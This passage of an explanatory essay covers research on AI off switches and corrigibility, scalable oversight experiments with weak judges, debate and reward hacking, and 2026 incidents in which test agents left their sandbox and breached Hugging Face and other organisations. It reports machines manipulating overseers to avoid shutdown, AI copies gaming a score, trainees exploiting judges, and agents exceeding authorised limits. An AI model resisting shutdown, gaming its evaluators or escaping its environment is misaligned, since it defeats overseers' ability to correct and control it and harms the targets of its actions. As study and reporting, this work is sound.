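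Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. If engineers wire in an override the machine can't ignore, the person can ask for the safe action and stop the machine if it does anything else. Her payoff is then 1 in the 90% of cases without the bug and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the machine can find a way around the override, the losses return.

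A defender of Russell could reply that the designers should have made the machine uncertain about its own programming too. Carey answers that it would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that nobody can carry out such calculations in full. He would prefer a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify on its own and that works even if much of the rest of the machine is wrong. The machine would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. He thinks this is quite feasible within Russell's framework, but doesn't show how to do it.

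*Human Control* (2023), which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt, lists conditions under which a machine of Russell's kind does obey. Two of the conditions are that the person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed and that the machine has access to what she has observed. Anyone supervising a system whose work she can't check would struggle to meet the first.

### Paying a machine to accept shutdown

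The more direct approach is to give the machine its ordinary goal and also reward it for shutting down when somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues tried this and explain why it is harder than it sounds. They call a machine "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They wanted a machine that would shut down when told to, would neither prevent nor cause a button press, would build only machines that also obeyed the button, and would otherwise do its ordinary work.

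The first difficulty is setting the size of the reward for shutting down. Suppose a machine expects 100 points for its work, and there is an even chance that somebody will press the button. It can give up 5 of those points to persuade people against pressing it, which reduces the chance to 10%. If the reward for shutting down is *c*, leaving people alone is worth 50 + 0.5*c* and persuading them is worth 85.5 + 0.1*c*, so the machine manipulates them if *c* is below about 89. If it can instead give up 5 points to raise the chance to 90%, for instance by doing something alarming, it does so if *c* is above about 101.

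Only a reward between those figures is safe, and the range shrinks as manipulation becomes easier. A very persuasive machine might manipulate people with almost no effort, and then the reward would have to be almost exactly 100. The reward would also have to change whenever the machine's prospects changed.

Stuart Armstrong proposed continually adjusting the machine's reward so that its expected reward is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues found that a machine with a version of this correction does shut down and won't sacrifice any reward to influence the people in charge, but it also has no incentive to preserve the button. If it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it won't make any effort to have the machinery stop when the button is pressed.

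It also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to arrange for the button to be pressed. Suppose the machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If it builds an arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The correction gives it the same 10 points when the button is pressed, so it expects 10 points and builds the arm.

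Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing deception doesn't remove the problem, because the machine would still look for ways to mislead people without meeting its definition of deception. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build a machine that has no incentive to deceive, but in 2015 they didn't know how.

Researchers have since proposed other designs. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes machines that act as if shutdown were certain not to happen, and so have no reason to prevent it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggests making shutdown the machine's final goal, so that if it escaped human control it would switch itself off. Such a machine might threaten people to make them press the button, though Goldstein thinks this problem is not so serious. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to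 satisfy four of the five requirements set by Soares and colleagues, and to satisfy the fifth, which concerns building other machines, with an extension. Thorstad argues that the designs proposed so far tend to make machines considerably worse at their work, so companies may be reluctant to use them.

Nearly all these results concern a machine that assigns a number to every outcome and chooses the action with the highest average. Developers don't write such numbers into language models and have no setting for *p*. The motives that training produces may not fit any of these designs. The mathematics can show that a proposed goal would give a machine a reason to resist, but not how often trained systems have such goals.

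Thorstad suggests how a trained system might escape the dilemma. His dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A machine might likewise prefer to keep working until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. Paul Christiano has argued that training which rewards deference could produce a stable disposition of this kind, so that a system roughly willing to accept correction would help people fix its remaining faults. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), no result yet settles whether he is right. The dog example offers only limited encouragement, because the trainer was more intelligent than the dog.

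## AI systems overseen by weaker judges

Most research on off switches concerns idealised machines. Researchers in a field called scalable oversight experiment on real language models, having a weaker model or a less informed person supervise a stronger one. These experiments are the most direct test so far of Hinton's remark. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better on difficult tasks than the model did alone, and better than they did without it.

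### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked what would happen if people could no longer judge those answers, for instance when a model had written a million lines of complicated code. They had no superhuman model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human raters.

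They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it answer new questions and left its mistakes in. Next they trained a much larger model on those imperfect answers. Finally they trained the larger model on correct answers instead, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They report the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (best possible score − supervisor's score)

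Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, a student trained on the supervisor's answers gets 75%, and the same student would get 90% if trained on correct answers. The student has then recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A recovered share of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a share of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

The models all had the same general design as GPT-4, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing as training the smallest.

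| Task | Share recovered by ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers, which raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the gap was small | Training a series of models of intermediate size, each on the answers of the one before |
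| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels, though much of the gap remained |

The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. A large model has already learned a good deal about language and chess, so the supervisor's answers may only need to indicate which of the model's abilities to use. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though the training rewarded copying.

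The worst results came from predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to controlling a chatbot. Developers use a model of these preferences to decide which answers to reward, so errors in that model affect everything the chatbot learns from it. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further advances.

The reward for confidence helped because it let the student disagree with its supervisor. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could confirm that the student mostly disagreed where the supervisor was wrong. A supervisor without those answers couldn't tell whether the student disagreed because it was right or because it was pursuing a different goal. None of these students had goals that conflicted with the supervisor's. The experiment therefore shows that a weak supervisor can draw out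 a strong model's abilities, but it doesn't show that the supervisor could stop a model that was working against it.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports recovering a much higher share of the gap using methods that AI systems devised. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, sharing their findings, and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on computer code. Their second best recovered 75% on mathematics but made results on code worse.

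The success did not carry over to a large commercial model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 and gained half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, but they also say the copies tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

The people in this study were themselves supervising fast and capable researchers, but they had an advantage because they kept the correct answers hidden and could score every proposal automatically. Some of the copies tried to game the score, and their supervisors noticed and disqualified those entries. Anthropic expects the difficulty of evaluating ideas to hold back alignment research more than a shortage of ideas will, and warns that AI systems may eventually produce an "alien science" that people can't easily verify.

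### Judges who hear a debate

If a supervisor can't judge an answer herself, a second strong model might help her. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped telling the truth would be easier than lying when a capable opponent was looking for mistakes.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about science-fiction stories. Two models read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds, while a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. A judge who had not read the story then chose between the two answers. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and others guessed.

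| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model that could read the story got 92.5% right. Debate therefore recovered about 62% of the gap for the model judges, by Burns and colleagues' measure. It recovered at least 70% of the gap for human judges, since nobody can score above 100%.

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. This is encouraging because debate could improve as models get better at arguing. It also suggests that the danger Hinton described in 2023, of machines talking us into pulling levers, is greater when people hear from only one machine.

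But the judges lacked information, not intelligence. Someone who hasn't read a story is no less intelligent than someone who has, and a genuine quotation can settle the question for both. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

### How success falls as the gap widens

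*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how an overseer's chances of success depend on the gap in ability between it and the system it oversees. Language models of different strengths played four games in which one side tries to get past the other. The researchers measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They also separately rated each model's skill on each side of each game.

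Both kinds of rating use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *d* points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

The overseer is expected to win 50% of the time when the two are level and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. A 400-point gap in general ability can mean a larger or smaller gap in a particular game, because some games favour the overseer and some reward extra intelligence more than others.

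| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Code | Find a harmful flaw that another model has hidden | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate in this table, but the rate is only about one half, which a judge could match by tossing a coin. At this gap, she learns almost nothing from the debate. Engels and colleagues estimated the figures from lines fitted to the ratings rather than by counting games won.

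The success rates fall further as the gap widens, but in three of the four games the overseer's skill rose faster with general ability than that of the opponent trying to escape oversight. The exception was the code game, where more intelligent models did better because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid flaws better. An overseer only slightly weaker than the system it watches may therefore do quite well if given the right task.

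In nested oversight, people check a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose a game favours overseers so much that one who is 400 points less capable still has an even chance. With one model in between, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With two in between, the chance that all three steps succeed is 56%. If the game favours neither side, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with a single step and 6% with two.

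Engels and colleagues also consider how long people would keep control if oversight had to succeed repeatedly. If each round fails 1% of the time and a single failure ends control permanently, the chance of still being in control drops below one half after 69 rounds, which is less than six years at one round a month.

These games have limits. The models played roles that researchers assigned, and a model that can describe an escape convincingly might be unable to carry it out. The debates also relied on the debaters opposing each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate against the judge.

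### Why checking can be easier than doing

The hope that weaker judges can supervise stronger systems depends on the assumption that a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. This is true for some problems. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 could divide it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. If somebody tells her that the answer is 83 times 97, she can check it with one multiplication. The check works even if the person who supplied the answer is far better at arithmetic than she is, or is lying.

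A debate can extend this advantage to long arguments, where a reviewer who checks a few steps at random will probably miss an error. If one of 1,024 steps is false, a second model that knows which one can tell her which half of the argument contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds only one step is left, and she can check it without understanding the other 1,023.

The method fails if the second model can't find the error either. Some arguments are wrong in a way that is hard to trace to any one step, and a dishonest debater may be able to construct such arguments. Researchers have proposed more complicated forms of debate to deal with this, but most of that work is theoretical.

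Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker judge that can see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, and in the other two it made no difference. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

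The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested its objections instead of repeating them. It could help even when the judge was much worse at solving the puzzles than the model it was judging. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of them, against 62.5% for the model it was judging, yet the critic raised its score by 14 points. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the result suggests that a judge can be much less capable than the system it supervises, as long as it can follow up a specific objection.

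Many of the things people want from AI cannot be checked this way. A government might ask a superintelligence for a plan to end a recession, and economists could disagree about the plan's merits for years after it was carried out. Checking that something does no harm is also harder than checking that it works. A program can pass every test of its intended function and still do something else that nobody thought to test for. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research that found larger models produce work that is harder to criticise, although they are also better critics.

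### Training against a judge

Supplying rewards for a model in training is harder than choosing between two finished answers, because the model changes in response to the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the harder task in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used RLAIF, which trains a model on another model's ratings, to train a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The researchers withheld the correct answers from the model in training and used them to measure its progress.

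Without a critic, the trainee soon learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers, and its rewards kept rising while the share of problems it solved fell. Adding a critic, the same model in a second role, kept the judge reliable for much longer. At its best, the trainee solved 74.7% of the problems with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between the last two figures.

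The judge itself solved 66.7% of the problems. If the supervisor's own score is the starting point, as it is for Burns and colleagues, the trainee recovered about 56% of the gap without debate and 76% with it. Both are respectable results for a weaker supervisor, but the one without debate holds only at the best moment in training. Someone without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop and might train past that moment, so debate's greater stability probably matters more than the two points it adds.

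Kenton and colleagues also tried an even weaker judge. The trainee learned to exploit it faster, but another round of debate made up for this. In another test, they instructed the model to behave badly, which brings the experiment closer to a conflict of goals. Training still made the model more accurate, and training with debate improved accuracy more than training with the judge alone.

The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's objections, however. Without a limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy improved but the critic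 learned to exploit the judge.

### People as judges

People may be better or worse judges than small language models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. The judges were not experts, and about half began with a false general belief about the subject. Each either judged one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser.

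People who read a debate chose the right claim 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before reading it. A single adviser made no significant difference. Groups did better, and a weighted vote raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate undid much of the harm that false beliefs had done, but it didn't make the individual judges reliable. With two claims to choose from, a coin toss would be right half the time. The percentages suggest that 92 people judged alone after reading a debate on the same claim. In a group of that size, chance could account for the difference between 57.6% and 50%.

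With models as judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Discussion among judges didn't always help either. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In diverse panels, minorities switched to the right answer more often than they gave it up.

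Companies may be using few of these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, although developers were applying other techniques to control AI agents while the agents worked.

### From two models to people and a superintelligence

All of these experiments use a small gap as a stand-in for a large one that researchers can't study. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the large gap may be harder to deal with. First, their strong models had learned from human writing, which contains many examples of people doing the tasks well, so good performance was easy to draw out. A future model would have no human-written examples of superhuman work to learn from. Second, such a model would have learned so much about people that it might learn to predict what its human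 supervisors would say, including their mistakes. The strong models in the experiment had trouble copying a small model's mistakes.

The researchers also had answer keys, which they used to work out how often the judge was wrong, which debates helped and whether training had gone too far. If people supervise a superintelligence on problems only it can solve, they may not know that their supervision is failing. They could practise on problems with known answers, but a system that recognised these problems might behave differently on them.

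The experiments may be too pessimistic in one respect. Their judges could mostly only read and decide, while people can examine a model's internal workings, limit its access, run it many times and take months over an important decision. People can also use other AI systems as assistants to keep the gap in ability small at each step, but this works only if the assistants are on the side of the people using them. The debates gave weak judges some power over strong models by setting one strong model against another, much as Mahmud II needed loyal artillery against the janissaries.

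Christiano, who helped develop training on people's ratings, shared the stage with Hinton in Toronto in November 2026. Field reports that both men called that method a temporary fix. Hinton said a system that produces answers people like is not necessarily pursuing the goals those people intended. Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The experiments cannot confirm or refute that forecast, because they measure how well judges recognise good work, and a takeover also depends on the systems' goals and what they can access.

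### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents whose cybersecurity skills OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test would score them. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel told Egan that such models are "not evil" but "amoral", and were just trying to complete their goals. METR's finding fits that description, and the case resembles the extinctions in which people did great damage without malice. Goertzel also said that the agents didn't know they were cheating. That is harder to establish, because a system can understand a rule without caring about it.

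The incidents don't show that the agents were more intelligent than their overseers. The agents were very good at one kind of work, there were a great many of them, and nobody was watching closely enough. The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI says it found out only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, in some cases as early as April. Investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack could reconstruct what had happened and suggest a motive, so the agents' behaviour was not beyond human understanding. Closer monitoring can correct a lack of attention, but it would not help overseers who couldn't understand what they saw.

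Large numbers of agents make attention harder to maintain, though. Egan reports that Hinton said in a panel discussion at Ai4 that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past a safeguard, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 70%, even if none of them were cleverer than the engineers who built the safeguard.

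Both companies could still stop their systems once they knew about the problem. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, according to OpenAI, another agent got round a restriction during training. The company stopped that run and paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. Stopping a system is part of control, but the companies had not kept these systems within bounds beforehand. A pause also depends on somebody noticing a problem, and Hugging Face made the July attack public four days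 before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.
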